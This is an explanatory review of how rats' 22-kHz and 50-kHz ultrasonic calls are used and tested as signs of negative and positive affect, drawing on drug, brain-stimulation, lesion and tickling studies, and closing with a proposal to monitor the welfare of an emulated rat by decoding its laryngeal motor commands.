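Drug companies and laboratories have used 22-kHz calls to screen anxiety drugs. Simola describes the usual method, in which the experimenter puts a rat in a soundproof chamber and gives it foot shocks at unpredictable times. After several such sessions, the rat gives 22-kHz calls as soon as it is back in the chamber. On the test day, the experimenter gives the rat the drug and returns it to the chamber without shocking it. A fall in calling therefore can't come from the drug dulling the pain of a shock, as it could if researchers counted calls during or just after shocks.

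Several drugs that relieve anxiety in people reduce 22-kHz calls, including diazepam (Valium), buspirone, and antidepressants such as fluoxetine (Prozac). Pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes anxiety, increases them. Amphetamine excites the nervous system, as pentylenetetrazole does, but it increases 50-kHz calls. This difference would be unexpected if the calls reflected only how aroused the rats were. However, the rats given pentylenetetrazole were already in a place they associated with shocks, which may have contributed to the difference.

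The test also produces false negatives. Chlordiazepoxide and zolpidem act on the same receptor as diazepam but reduce the calls much less. Alprazolam and several antidepressants prescribed for panic work well, so Simola suggests that the calls may resemble panic more than everyday anxiety. A drug that fails to reduce 22-kHz calls might still relieve other kinds of anxiety.

Sedation is the greater problem. Diazepam often reduces 22-kHz calls only at doses close to those that sedate a rat. But drugs that reduce these calls often also make rats behave less anxiously in other tests, such as a raised maze with open and enclosed arms. Rats have to explore the open arms to seem less anxious, so sedation alone is unlikely to produce that result. Agreement between the tests is much better evidence of reduced anxiety than a fall in calls alone.

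Morphine reduces 22-kHz calls in rats with lasting pain. But morphine acts on both the sensation of pain and the distress that comes with it, so the reduction does not show which of the two the calls reflected. Simola and Brudzynski both think the calls more likely reflect distress or anxiety, which fits the finding that pain alone does not reliably trigger them.

### Carbachol and the two arousal systems

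A drug can also produce 22-kHz calls without any threat. In 1990 Brudzynski and Bihari reported that rats made these calls after an injection into the brain of carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine. Later work found that carbachol has this effect across a large area in the middle and front of the brain, including parts of the hypothalamus. The rats also crouch and freeze. Larger doses produce more calls, and atropine, which blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors, prevents the calls.

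Brudzynski's case for an acetylcholine system opposed to the dopamine one is based mainly on these experiments. In this account, neurons in the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus, a part of the brainstem, release acetylcholine in the areas where carbachol works, which puts the rat in an anxious state. Noradrenaline, serotonin, nicotine and orexin (a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness) can change the rate of calls already under way, but injecting them into the brain does not start sustained calling.

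The evidence that the two systems oppose each other comes from combining drugs. Rats given carbachol make fewer 22-kHz calls if they then receive a drug that activates the dopamine system, and carbachol reduces the running that amphetamine causes. Brudzynski concludes that a rapid fall in either kind of call can itself indicate a shift towards the opposite state.

A fall in 50-kHz calls does not by itself show that a rat feels worse, since morphine lowered these calls even in rats that found it rewarding. Blocking dopamine also lowers 50-kHz calls without automatically raising 22-kHz calls, as Brudzynski acknowledges, so losing the positive state does not necessarily bring on the negative one. Calls can also change type as a drug's effect fades. After a large dose of carbachol, rats go from 22-kHz calls to a burst of 50-kHz calls, and the burst is larger if the first response was stronger.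 Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, stops this rebound. The burst may express relief, or it may only be the system behind 50-kHz calls switching on after the one behind 22-kHz calls. Someone who started recording late would hear only the 50-kHz calls and miss the bad state before them.

The carbachol experiments also don't show whether the rat feels bad. Brudzynski infers a negative state from the crouching and freezing, but the drug could trigger a whole defensive pattern, including the calls, without the distress that normally goes with it. It would help to know whether rats avoid a place where they have had carbachol. The case for the negative system currently depends more on the calls and posture themselves than the case for the positive system, which is supported by the finding that rats work for amphetamine injections.

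The effects of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that often makes people sleepy, are even harder to explain by valence. Burgdorf and colleagues gave it to 20 female rats and tickled them 15 minutes later. The drug reduced both frequency-modulated 50-kHz calls (p < 0.005) and 22-kHz calls (p < 0.01). If each drop reflected a shift in valence, the first would mean the rats felt worse and the second that they felt better.

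The researchers attribute the fall in 22-kHz calls to reduced anxiety, but sedation would explain the fall in both types of call more simply. The rats' movement did not change significantly, but the average number of lines they crossed fell by 30%, from 8.0 to 5.6, so that result is weak evidence against sedation. Histamine might also contribute to both arousal systems. In any of these cases, someone who counted only one type of call would have inferred a change in valence that the other type contradicts.

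### Wanting and liking

A rat can work hard for a reward that it does not much enjoy. Researchers therefore distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. They have usually linked wanting to dopamine and liking to the brain's own opioids. If 50-kHz calls depend on dopamine, they may show mainly what a rat wants.

Much of the evidence on timing supports this. Rats call while they wait for play, and they called far more before the chocolate arrived than after. *Inter-individual diversity and intra-individual stability of amphetamine-induced sensitization of frequency-modulated 50-kHz vocalization* recorded rats for ten minutes before each of a series of amphetamine injections. The rats made almost no frequency-modulated calls before the first two injections, but many before later ones. The drug was not yet in their bodies, so these calls reflected what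 they had learned to expect. The findings on morphine fit as well, since rats call little while on the drug but can call a lot when they return to a place where they had it.

Brudzynski argues that the calls express both. In his view, the positive state behind them is an active one, in which the rat looks forward to a reward and seeks it out, and is distinct from quiet satisfaction. He suggests that rats call often in an early phase of reward, which depends on dopamine, and rarely or not at all in a later phase, which depends on opioids.

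The calls during tickling are the best evidence that the calls also reflect liking. In the affective bias test, the rats that called most during tickling later showed the strongest preference for the food they had found after it. But a rat between bouts of tickling is also waiting for the next one, so this result does not isolate liking. The chocolate calls that rise and then fall in pitch may isolate it better, because rats give them while eating and give fewer per gram eaten after naloxone.

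Erden and colleagues note that the evidence for dopamine's role in the euphoria people feel after taking stimulants is weak. A drug could therefore release dopamine and make a rat call more without giving it much pleasure.

Under Paul and Mendl's definition, expecting a reward is positive affect, so calls that show wanting can still be a sign of a good state. This works well for a young rat about to play, but less well for a rat in withdrawal that returns to the cage where it used to get morphine. Simola suggests that such calls could be used to measure craving, which people generally find unpleasant. The difference may be whether the reward is coming. A researcher who hears many 50-kHz calls from a waiting rat should therefore find out what it is waiting for and whether the rat usually gets it.

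### Separating affect from movement, breathing and sedation

Testing a drug both in a situation that normally evokes 22-kHz calls and in one that normally evokes 50-kHz calls can rule out several explanations. The table shows how each kind of drug effect should change the calls if it acts alone.

| What the drug does | 22-kHz calls under threat | 50-kHz calls during tickling | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
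| Relieves anxiety | Fall | Stay the same or rise | Stays the same or rises |
| Reduces pleasure or wanting | Stay the same or rise | Fall | May fall |
| Sedates the rat | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Impairs breathing or the larynx | Fall | Fall | May stay the same |

Drugs often do several of these things at once. Flupenthixol, for example, fits the second row, but it also reduced movement, so part of its effect could have come from the third. Testing a range of doses helps, because a dose that changes calling but not movement is easier to interpret. Rats must also call often enough without the drug for a decrease to be measurable. Few of the tickled rats' calls were 22-kHz calls, so flupenthixol could not have lowered their number much.

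A drug that slows sniffing will lower 50-kHz calls even if the rat's feelings stay the same. Suppose a rat takes 600 fast sniffs in a session and calls on 15% of them, which gives 90 calls. If the drug halves the number of fast sniffs, the rat gives 45 calls, although it still calls on 15% of them. If that percentage also falls, slower sniffing cannot be the whole explanation.

A drug may raise calling simply because it makes the rat more excited in general. Wright and colleagues' design deals with this problem well because it measures calls and movement while the rat is drugged, then lets the rat choose a place once the drug is out of its body.

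## Testing the calls with brain stimulation, lesions and recordings

An implanted electrode acts on a much smaller area of the brain than a drug injected into the body does. Letting a rat switch on the current itself also shows whether it wants more. In the main experiment of this kind, every rat whose electrode reliably evoked 50-kHz calls also worked for the current. In later experiments, however, rats have kept working for stimulation after they stopped calling, and have kept calling after they stopped seeking what made them call.

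### Mapping the sites that evoke calls

Burgdorf and colleagues implanted electrodes in 47 female rats, in regions already known to be involved in reward. They tested each rat in three steps:

1. The experimenter gave three ten-second bursts of current, half an hour apart. Earlier work had shown that this pattern releases as much dopamine as possible when applied to the ventral tegmental area.
2. The experimenter then looked for the weakest current that had any visible effect, starting at 5 microamps and going up in steps of 5 until the rat called, turned or began to eat. An effect counted if it appeared in at least three of four repeats.
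3. The rat moved to a box with a bar. Each press switched on the current for half a second or less. The experimenter gave a few free bursts to get the rat started and raised the current every three minutes until it pressed vigorously.

A rat counted as self-stimulating if it pressed the bar at least three times a minute, well above the rate of about 0.4 presses a minute without any reward.

All 26 rats with repeatable calls also stimulated themselves. Of the rats that stimulated themselves, 81% had repeatable calls, and none of the others did. The remaining numbers follow from these figures:

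| | Repeatable 50-kHz calls | No repeatable calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulated | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Did not self-stimulate | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 47 |

Calls were a good guide to reward, as all 26 rats that called also stimulated themselves. If calling and self-stimulation had been unrelated, only about 18 of the 26 would have done so (26 × 32/47), because 32 of the 47 rats did overall. Some call-evoking sites could still be unrewarding. If one in nine were, a sample of 26 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

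The lack of repeatable calls was a less reliable sign that the stimulation was unrewarding. Six of the 21 rats without such calls (29%) still worked for the current.

The table also has little evidence on unpleasant stimulation. Burgdorf and colleagues aimed at reward regions, and the 15 rats that did not press may have found the current neutral. A stronger test would include sites where rats work to switch the current off, and check that stimulating these sites evokes no 50-kHz calls. The result might not be clear-cut. In *The Effects of Electrical and Optical Stimulation of Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons*, Scardochio, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2015) tried a stronger current in one rat, and stimulation through the same electrode evoked both 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls.

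The sites that evoked calls were the prefrontal cortex, the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the lateral preoptic area, the lateral hypothalamus, the ventral tegmental area and the raphe, a group of cells in the brainstem. Earlier studies had found that rats stimulate themselves most vigorously at these same sites. Many of them are connected by the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that carries dopamine axons forward from the midbrain. In 1976 Jürgens found a similar overlap in squirrel monkeys, which made trill calls when stimulated in many of the same regions and would also stimulate themselves there.

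Burgdorf and colleagues could not record calls while the rats were pressing the bar, because the bar and the stimulator made too much noise. The calls in the table therefore come from stimulation that the experimenter delivered. The experiment shows that calling and self-stimulation share sites in the brain, but not whether a rat calls while it is stimulating itself.

### Calls before and after the current

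In 2000, Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp tested whether rats would call in anticipation of electrical brain stimulation. If the current simply forced the calls out, they should start only when it did. *Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Associative Learning Tasks*, a University of Lethbridge master's thesis (Walkey, 2025), describes the design. Nine rats received one second of stimulation in the ventral tegmental area every 20 seconds, for ten minutes at a time. No light or sound signaled the stimulation, but the regular interval let the rats learn when to expect it. Their 50-kHz calls increased in the last few seconds before each burst.

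No current was flowing at that moment, so the calls reflected what the rats had learned to expect. This is consistent with young rats calling while they wait for play. The result does not distinguish pleasure from excitement, since a rat might become excited before any event that matters to it. Scardochio and colleagues add that the 2000 study used a bat detector, which may have missed many calls. A full recording might therefore show a different peak before stimulation.

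Walkey repeated the experiment in three male rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and got a different result. The rats almost stopped calling for several seconds after each burst of stimulation. The rat that worked hardest for stimulation also called less as the next burst approached, at least on the last two days, while the other two showed no consistent pattern.

In another experiment with the same rats, a light came on for eight seconds before each burst of current. The rats made an average of 286 calls a day while the light was on and none in the eight seconds after the current. They had called almost as much in the eight seconds before the light came on, so the light made no clear difference.

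Rewarding stimulation can apparently silence a rat that is already calling, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each call signals a moment of pleasure. Walkey suggests that the stimulation briefly interrupts other behaviour. Walkey chose the electrode settings partly because they made the rats sniff, so a lack of sniffing is unlikely to explain the silence.

But this is weak evidence, because there were only three rats, Walkey could confirm the electrode's position in only one, and the statistical test treated the four days as the sample. It is also surprising that there were zero calls on every day, so a fault in the recording or the automatic call detection is worth ruling out. Walkey calls the findings exploratory.

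In contrast, when Scardochio and colleagues stimulated the same bundle in three other rats, calling began within about a second. They left five to six minutes between bursts, so the rats could not predict them. Walkey's rats received a burst every 20 seconds in one experiment and about every 90 seconds in the other. The results may differ because rats respond less to such frequent stimulation.

Scardochio and colleagues also measured dopamine directly, using carbon fibres in the nucleus accumbens that took a reading ten times a second. Dopamine rose at about the same time as calling but fell after about two seconds, while the calls went on for much longer. In 32% of cases, the current released dopamine without increasing calling, and the dopamine peaks were not noticeably smaller in those cases. A burst of dopamine may therefore contribute to calling, but it is not enough on its own. The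 current also releases several other chemicals that affect calling, including serotonin and noradrenaline, so dopamine may not be what starts the calls.

### Damage to the dopamine pathway

Stimulation can show that a pathway can evoke calls. To test whether rats need the pathway to call during tickling, Burgdorf and colleagues damaged it in two ways. In one group, they destroyed tissue in the ventral tegmental area on both sides of the brain by passing a current through the tip of a fine pin. In another, they injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, into the medial forebrain bundle. They then tickled the rats for two minutes and compared them with rats that had undergone sham surgery.

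| | Destroyed with current | Destroyed with toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine left in the region around the accumbens | 66% of controls | 8.5% of controls |
| Dopamine left in the dorsal striatum | 95% (no significant change) | 11% of controls |
| Frequency-modulated 50-kHz calls | Fewer | Fewer |
| Flat 50-kHz calls and 22-kHz calls | No significant change | No significant change |
| Movement during tickling | No significant change | Less |
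| Body weight | No significant change | Greater loss |

The toxin left the rats slow and thin, so they may have called less because of general weakness. It affected their movement about twice as strongly as their calls. The current avoided this problem, because the rats moved normally and still made fewer frequency-modulated calls.

However, the current was less selective, because this kind of lesion can also destroy fibres that only pass through the area (Shimoju, 2026, *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*). The current spared movement, whereas the method that was selective for dopamine neurons did not. A loss of dopamine is still the most likely explanation for the shared result, because it is the only effect both methods are known to have had.

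The claim that the lesions spared other calls is weaker, because tickled rats give few flat or 22-kHz calls even without lesions, which left little room for a decrease. Burgdorf and colleagues reply that diphenhydramine lowered 22-kHz calls from a similarly low level. But they tested each rat with and without that drug, which can reveal smaller changes than comparing eight lesioned rats with seven controls.

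More dopamine does not necessarily mean more calls, even if calling during tickling requires dopamine. *Extracellular Dopamine Levels in Nucleus Accumbens after Chronic Stress in Rats* divided young males into high and low callers, which averaged 268 and 159 calls per minute of tickling. In adulthood, the unstressed low callers had nearly twice as much dopamine in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens as the unstressed high callers (17.6 versus 9.0 units). Three weeks of stress reversed the order, because dopamine fell sharply in the low callers and tended to rise in the high callers.

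Each of those measurements averaged dopamine over 20 minutes while nobody was tickling the rat. Calls may depend on brief bursts of dopamine, which such an average would hide. The researchers also speculate that low callers clear dopamine more slowly and that their receptors have become less sensitive to it. Either way, measuring resting dopamine can't replace recording the rat's calls.

### Cells that respond to tickling and play

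Recordings can show what a rat's brain is doing while it calls, without damaging or stimulating the brain. In 2016 Ishiyama and Brecht recorded from the trunk region of the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals from the body. They compared brain activity with the rats' calls to find out what triggers or suppresses ticklishness, according to *If you give a rat a tickle*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of their paper.

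Cells in a brain region that responds to touch fired strongly when the rats were tickled, but they also fired when the rats chased the experimenter's hand without being touched, according to Science News' *Giggling rats help reveal how brain creates joy*. When the researchers then put the rats on a platform under bright light to make them anxious, tickling evoked few calls. Humboldt University of Berlin's *Why are we ticklish?* reports that the cells also became less active.

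The cells therefore do more than register touch, and their activity changes with the rat's state in the direction expected from the calls. But an anxious rat may hold itself stiffly or attend to the edge of the platform, and either could weaken the response of a touch area.

Ishiyama and Brecht also stimulated the trunk region electrically, and the rats called without being tickled. This shows that the cortex can help start calls. Knowing whether rats will also work to receive this stimulation would be useful. If they will not, the trunk region would be an exception to the pattern in the electrode-mapping experiment.

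#### Watching another rat being tickled

Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the somatosensory cortex of four rats while each watched another rat being tickled behind a transparent partition. Using four microphones, they could attribute about 91% of the calls to one rat or the other. The watching rats called while the other rat was being tickled, and they called and jumped after it jumped. Video and sound recordings of tickling had little effect, and some rats slept through them.

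Kaufmann and colleagues recorded 545 cells, of which 273 responded strongly when the rat itself was tickled. As a group, these 273 cells also responded, but much more weakly, when the rat watched another rat being tickled. Some cells in the region also fired when the rat itself called, and fired a little when the other rat called. Kaufmann and colleagues consider whether the cells mirror what the other rat feels. If they do, this would be evidence that a listener shares the caller's state.

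A control condition makes mirroring hard to establish. When the experimenter wiggled a hand in the empty compartment, the watching rats called and many of the same cells fired. The rats had been tickled shortly before, so the hand may just have led them to expect more tickling. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the watchers also responded to the other rat's jumps and calls when no hand was present, but a jumping neighbour may also signal that play is about to start. They conclude that they cannot distinguish mirroring from the expectation of play. This matters for judging a rat's affect because a rat can call in response to what is happening to its neighbour.

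#### The periaqueductal gray

The periaqueductal gray is involved in play as well as in calling. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) found cells in this region that respond to both play and tickling. When they silenced the region, the rats played less and became less ticklish. Science News' *Playful behavior in rats is controlled by a specific area* reports that the cells were active in several kinds of play.

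If silencing this region had reduced only the calls, it might just have blocked signals to the larynx. The loss of play suggests a wider effect, because rats can chase a hand without using the larynx. The region may therefore help to produce a playful state as well as the calls that go with it. But the rats could also have played less because they were more fearful or could no longer organise the movements of play.

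In people, tickling accompanied by laughter also activates the periaqueductal gray, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, according to *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, a review of tickling research. This overlap is suggestive, but it does not show that tickled rats and tickled people feel the same thing, because most of the human studies were designed to explain laughter, and people can laugh at a tickle they dislike.

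### Seeking without calls, and calls without seeking

If calls and seeking both expressed a single state, one should rarely occur without the other. Scardochio and colleagues tested this with light, which allows more precise stimulation than an electrode. They made dopamine neurons in the midbrain of male rats sensitive to light, implanted an optical fibre above the neurons, and let the rats press a lever for one-second trains of light pulses. The light became available about every 20 seconds during two-hour sessions. In other sessions, the rats received the light without pressing the lever.

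The rats called a lot at first, about as much as after a stimulant drug, and trills were the most common type. Within half an hour calling had fallen to about one call a minute, and it stayed there for the rest of the session. But the rats kept pressing throughout, and if anything they pressed faster towards the end.

A tired larynx is unlikely to explain the silence, since rats on amphetamine can make more than 50 calls a minute for at least an hour. The light was still rewarding long after it had stopped evoking calls, so the rats were not pressing just out of habit. When the researchers switched off the laser after an hour in four other rats, the rats soon stopped pressing, and they started again when the light came back.

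The result comes from only four rats, after the researchers excluded two that called little and one that did not call in the tests. They also inferred dopamine release in this experiment from other work. But the effect was large, and the pattern was the same under all four schedules. A listener relying on the calls alone would have concluded that nothing good was happening to the rats in the second hour.

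Shimoju's experiment had the opposite result. She held each of ten male rats by the skin of the back and stroked its belly for 30 seconds, which makes rats give many 50-kHz calls. She then put the rat in a corner of its home cage and timed how long it took to approach and touch her hand, up to 30 seconds. She did this before and after injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a part of the thalamus that relays touch from the body to the cortex.

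| | Before muscimol | After muscimol | Before salt water | After salt water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-kHz calls during stroking | 69 | 91 | 75 | 88 |
| 50-kHz calls in the 30 seconds after stroking | 54 | 64 | 61 | 68 |
| Seconds to approach the hand | 1.4 | 28.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The rats called as much as before but almost stopped approaching the hand. They still walked and reared normally, although two slipped slightly with their forepaws and the group explored less. Flat calls became somewhat more common. Shimoju concludes that the thalamic region matters for seeking a pleasant touch but not for the positive emotion the touch evokes.

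That reading assumes that the calls reflect the emotion, which is the point at issue. The rats may also have wanted the hand as much as before and failed to reach it. Shimoju suggests that silencing the region could impair the attention and orientation a rat needs to act on what it wants. The experiment does show that approach can be a misleading check on the calls. A researcher would have concluded from approach alone that the rats no longer liked being stroked, and from the calls alone that nothing had changed.

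The rats still called even though the usual relay to the touch cortex was silent, so calling may not require the cortical cells that Ishiyama and Brecht recorded. Shimoju suggests that touch signals reach the periaqueductal gray through the brainstem. If so, the cortex could add to calling during tickling without being its source.

### Does bar pressing show that the calls mean pleasure?

The electrode-mapping experiment supports the calls as a measure of positive feeling only to the extent that bar pressing is itself a sign of a good state, and there is reason to doubt that it always is. Burgdorf and colleagues describe the dopamine system behind self-stimulation as the basis of a general urge to seek, needed to obtain every kind of reward. That urge is closer to wanting than to liking. Walkey recounts that Robert Heath stimulated the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, in depressed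 patients, who wanted the stimulation but did not describe it as explicitly pleasurable.

The objection is then that this test is circular. Stimulating the dopamine system makes a rat press the lever and also makes it call. If both behaviors come from the same urge, the 26 rats that did both show only that two measures of that urge agree. Lesions do not avoid this problem, because a rat that has lost its urge to seek should also call less, regardless of what it enjoys.

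One answer is that the mapping experiment validates the calls in a limited sense. By Paul and Mendl's definition, electrical current that a rat works for is a reward and produces positive affect. The experiment could have failed to validate the calls, because some of the 26 rats might not have pressed for the current. But we learn much less from it about whether a rat is enjoying itself as well as wanting something.

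A second answer to the objection comes from the experiment with light, in which the calls disappeared while the pressing went on. If calls and pressing were the same signal, the calls should have continued too. The objection is therefore too strong as it stands, because the calls reflect something that pressing does not. That something may be pleasure, which faded while the compulsion remained. Scardochio and colleagues suggest that trills might distinguish positive affect from mere reinforcement. If they are right, the calls measure enjoyment better than bar pressing does.

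But novelty, surprise or general excitement could have faded over the same half hour, and the loss of any of them would also explain the silence. The experiment included no other sign of how the rats felt, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It does show that agreement between calls and pressing depends on when the researcher looks. This weakens the circularity objection, but it also weakens the reassurance that the mapping experiment seemed to give.

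A test of pleasure would need a measure that does not depend on the rat continuing to seek the stimulation, and the affective bias test could provide one. Researchers could give rats a food pellet hidden in one digging material after ten minutes of self-stimulation, when they are still calling, and the same food in another material after 90 minutes, when they are silent but still pressing the bar. If the calls follow pleasure, the rats should later prefer the material from the ten-minute sessions. Control sessions of the same lengths without stimulation would show how much of this preference comes from time in the box. Learning about food may also depend on dopamine, so the test would not be completely independent, but it would separate two moments that seem equally good if judged by bar pressing alone.

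## Whether an emulation's motor output could serve the same purpose

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. An emulated rat would have no larynx, but if the copy were good enough, its simulated neurons would still send the commands that make a live rat call. Someone could use those commands to judge whether the emulation was in a good or bad state. Nobody can try this yet, because nobody has emulated a rat. The closest working models are of fruit flies, and people can easily mistake their lifelike movement for evidence that the brain has been copied faithfully.

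### Emulations and trained imitations

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up.

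The same distinction applies to virtual animals. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an artificial neural network that learned from recordings of real flies to make a simulated fly body walk and fly. In 2024, Aldarondo and colleagues similarly trained networks to make a simulated rat body copy the movements of real rats. Activity in the networks predicted some of the activity in movement areas of real rats' brains.

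Training rewarded the virtual rat for matching recorded movements, not for finding food or staying safe, and its wiring was not copied from a real rat. If the recordings had included calls, it could have learned to chirp when tickled without having any state for the chirps to express. An emulation's calls are evidence of affect only if they have the same causes as a live rat's calls.

### What exists in 2026

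An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Google Research's *a connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system was released in September 2026, and a comparable map exists for a female. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. They also found that no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond.

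Several fly models drive a virtual body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model has about 140,000 neurons but controls the body through only a few signals. Separate controllers, trained to imitate flies, turn most of these signals into movements. The company compares this to driving a car with the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

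Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the danger of this kind of set-up by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body, with a trained network in between to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, but the walking came from the trained network, since a worm has no legs and its brain holds no information about how a fly walks.

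Muñoz Arias (*The cyborg fly*, 2026) tested what the wiring can do by itself. He ran the male and female connectomes as networks of about 160,000 simple model neurons each and connected them to simulated senses and muscles. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis, the tube they feed with, in all five runs. Leg joints also resisted being pushed. But neither fly could hold itself upright or walk on six legs without an engineered controller. When he rebuilt another group's model of a fly navigating by smell, he found that its success depended on a hand-written rule that used only one number from the network.

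A newer model from Janelia keeps more of the real connections to the body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, some of the neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies. This is better evidence than realistic walking because it checks the model's neural activity as well as its output.

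Many other demonstrations are stunts. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined a wave of them, including a fly connectome that played a video game, and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

The fly's proboscis signal is the closest equivalent in these models to a rat's call, since it normally accompanies something good. A single motor neuron, MN9, drives it. In Muñoz Arias's tests, sugar made this neuron fire at about 51 spikes a second in the male model but only 20 in the female. An observer who took any rate above 30 as a sign of something good would have concluded that only the male had tasted sugar. Because the response is a simple reflex, it may not be evidence of a wider state in either fly.

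### Why anyone should monitor an emulated rat

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* adds that contrary evidence could override the assumption. Sandberg's example is an emulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's.

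In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Neither measure would protect a rat from fear or loneliness. His principle also gives a default for how to treat an emulation but no way to tell how it is doing at a particular moment.

Researchers may not check an emulation's motor output for signs of feeling unless someone gives them a reason to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) observes that scientists already run large brain simulations to study disease, often with no sign of ethical reflection. It cites a 2024 study simulating Parkinson's disease, which says in passing that virtual interventions have no limits.

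There seems to be no published proposal to monitor an emulation's welfare through its calls or any other motor output. Sandberg came close when he told Ars Technica that a pinched rat squeals, and asked whether pinching a simulated one would be as bad. An old forum post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, describes a hypothetical case in which hardware attached to the right neurons of an emulated person under torture would let us "hear the simulation screaming". Neither suggests using such sounds to monitor welfare, so the argument for doing so is untested.

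A faithful emulation would contain the whole pathway from the forebrain to the motor neurons for the larynx and breathing, so a state that makes the live rat call should make the emulation send the same commands. The muscles and the air jet turn those commands into sound but add no information about how the rat feels, so an observer could use the commands instead of the sound.

Reading the emulation's motor commands would also avoid some problems with microphones. Footsteps could not be mistaken for calls, and researchers would know which of two rats was calling. They could also use the tests on live rats as a starting point for working out what the signals mean.

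Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests that humanlike emulations might pay for protection or move to a better jurisdiction, but animal emulations could not sign contracts or easily communicate their choices. He considers letting other people sue on their behalf. Those people would need evidence, and one source would be a log of the emulation's motor commands to its larynx.

### From motor signals to calls

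Researchers would first have to choose which neurons to read. The obvious ones are the motor neurons for the laryngeal muscles and those for the muscles that push air out. The second group is in the spinal cord, which a brain emulation might not include. In that case, researchers could read the neurons in the nucleus retroambiguus that drive that group.

The next step is to convert the timing. Emulations may run slower or faster than a real brain, so a call's length on the laboratory clock is not its length for the emulated rat. If s is the speed of the emulation relative to a live brain, then

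model time = clock time × s

If an emulation runs at one-tenth speed, a call that lasts 50 milliseconds in model time takes 500 milliseconds on the clock. An observer who forgot to convert might mistake this chirp for an alarm call because it lasts longer than 300 milliseconds. The conversion gives 500 × 0.1 = 50 milliseconds, the right length for a 50-kHz call. Rates change too, so six calls per second would look like 0.6. At ten times normal speed, a one-second alarm call would last only 100 milliseconds on the clock and could be mistaken for a chirp. Because the speed may vary during a run, labeling every spike with its model time is safest.

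The readings also have to be frequent enough to capture the rhythm of a trill. The laryngeal muscles contract about 100 times a second during a trill, so this takes more than 200 readings per second of model time. Eon's fly exchanges signals between brain and body only every 15 milliseconds, or about 67 times a second. At that rate, 100 contractions a second would look like 33, just as a recorder that samples too slowly turns a high tone into a false low one. Logging the spikes inside the brain model would avoid this, but feedback from the body would still arrive too slowly.

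Researchers could then train a decoder on live rats, using recordings of muscle activity and air pressure like those of Riede and colleagues, with the sound recorded at the same time. From what researchers know about how rats produce the calls, the commands should look roughly like this:

| Call | Breath out, in model time | Laryngeal muscles |
|---|---|---|
| 22-kHz call | Over 300 ms | Nearly steady |
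| Flat 50-kHz call | 10 to 150 ms | Nearly steady |
| Trill | 10 to 150 ms | Contract about every 10 ms |
| 50-kHz call with jumps in pitch | 10 to 150 ms | Possibly the same as for a flat call |

The calls in the last row are a problem, because telling them from flat calls would probably require a simulated larynx as well. But a decoder that relied on length would at least group the long 44-kHz calls with the alarm calls.

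The decoder must not learn from the emulation itself, so it should be finished before anyone connects the two. If researchers adjusted the decoder until the emulated rat chirped when tickled, it could end up like the translator between the worm and the fly.

Shuffling the emulation's wiring gives a further check, which Muñoz Arias used on his flies. If shuffled versions chirp just as much when tickled, the calls don't depend on the rat's wiring. With n shuffled versions, the chance that the real one calls more than all of them by luck is

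1 / (n + 1)

so it takes 19 shuffled versions to bring this down to 5%. With five, it would be about 17%. Muñoz Arias counted results at either extreme, which doubles the chance to one in three, and therefore treated a single such result only as an indication.

### Repeating the tests on an emulation

Current methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so researchers would have to record the rat's calls beforehand. The emulation should show the same lasting calling habits as the original rat. If the rat called often and the emulation rarely did, something would have gone wrong with the emulation, whether or not the calls measure affect.

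To simulate tickling, the researchers would activate the touch neurons of the nape and belly in the right sequence, ideally in a virtual body that a virtual hand could turn over. They would then run a virtual affective bias test. As with live rats, emulations that called more during tickling should show a stronger preference for the digging material paired with it.

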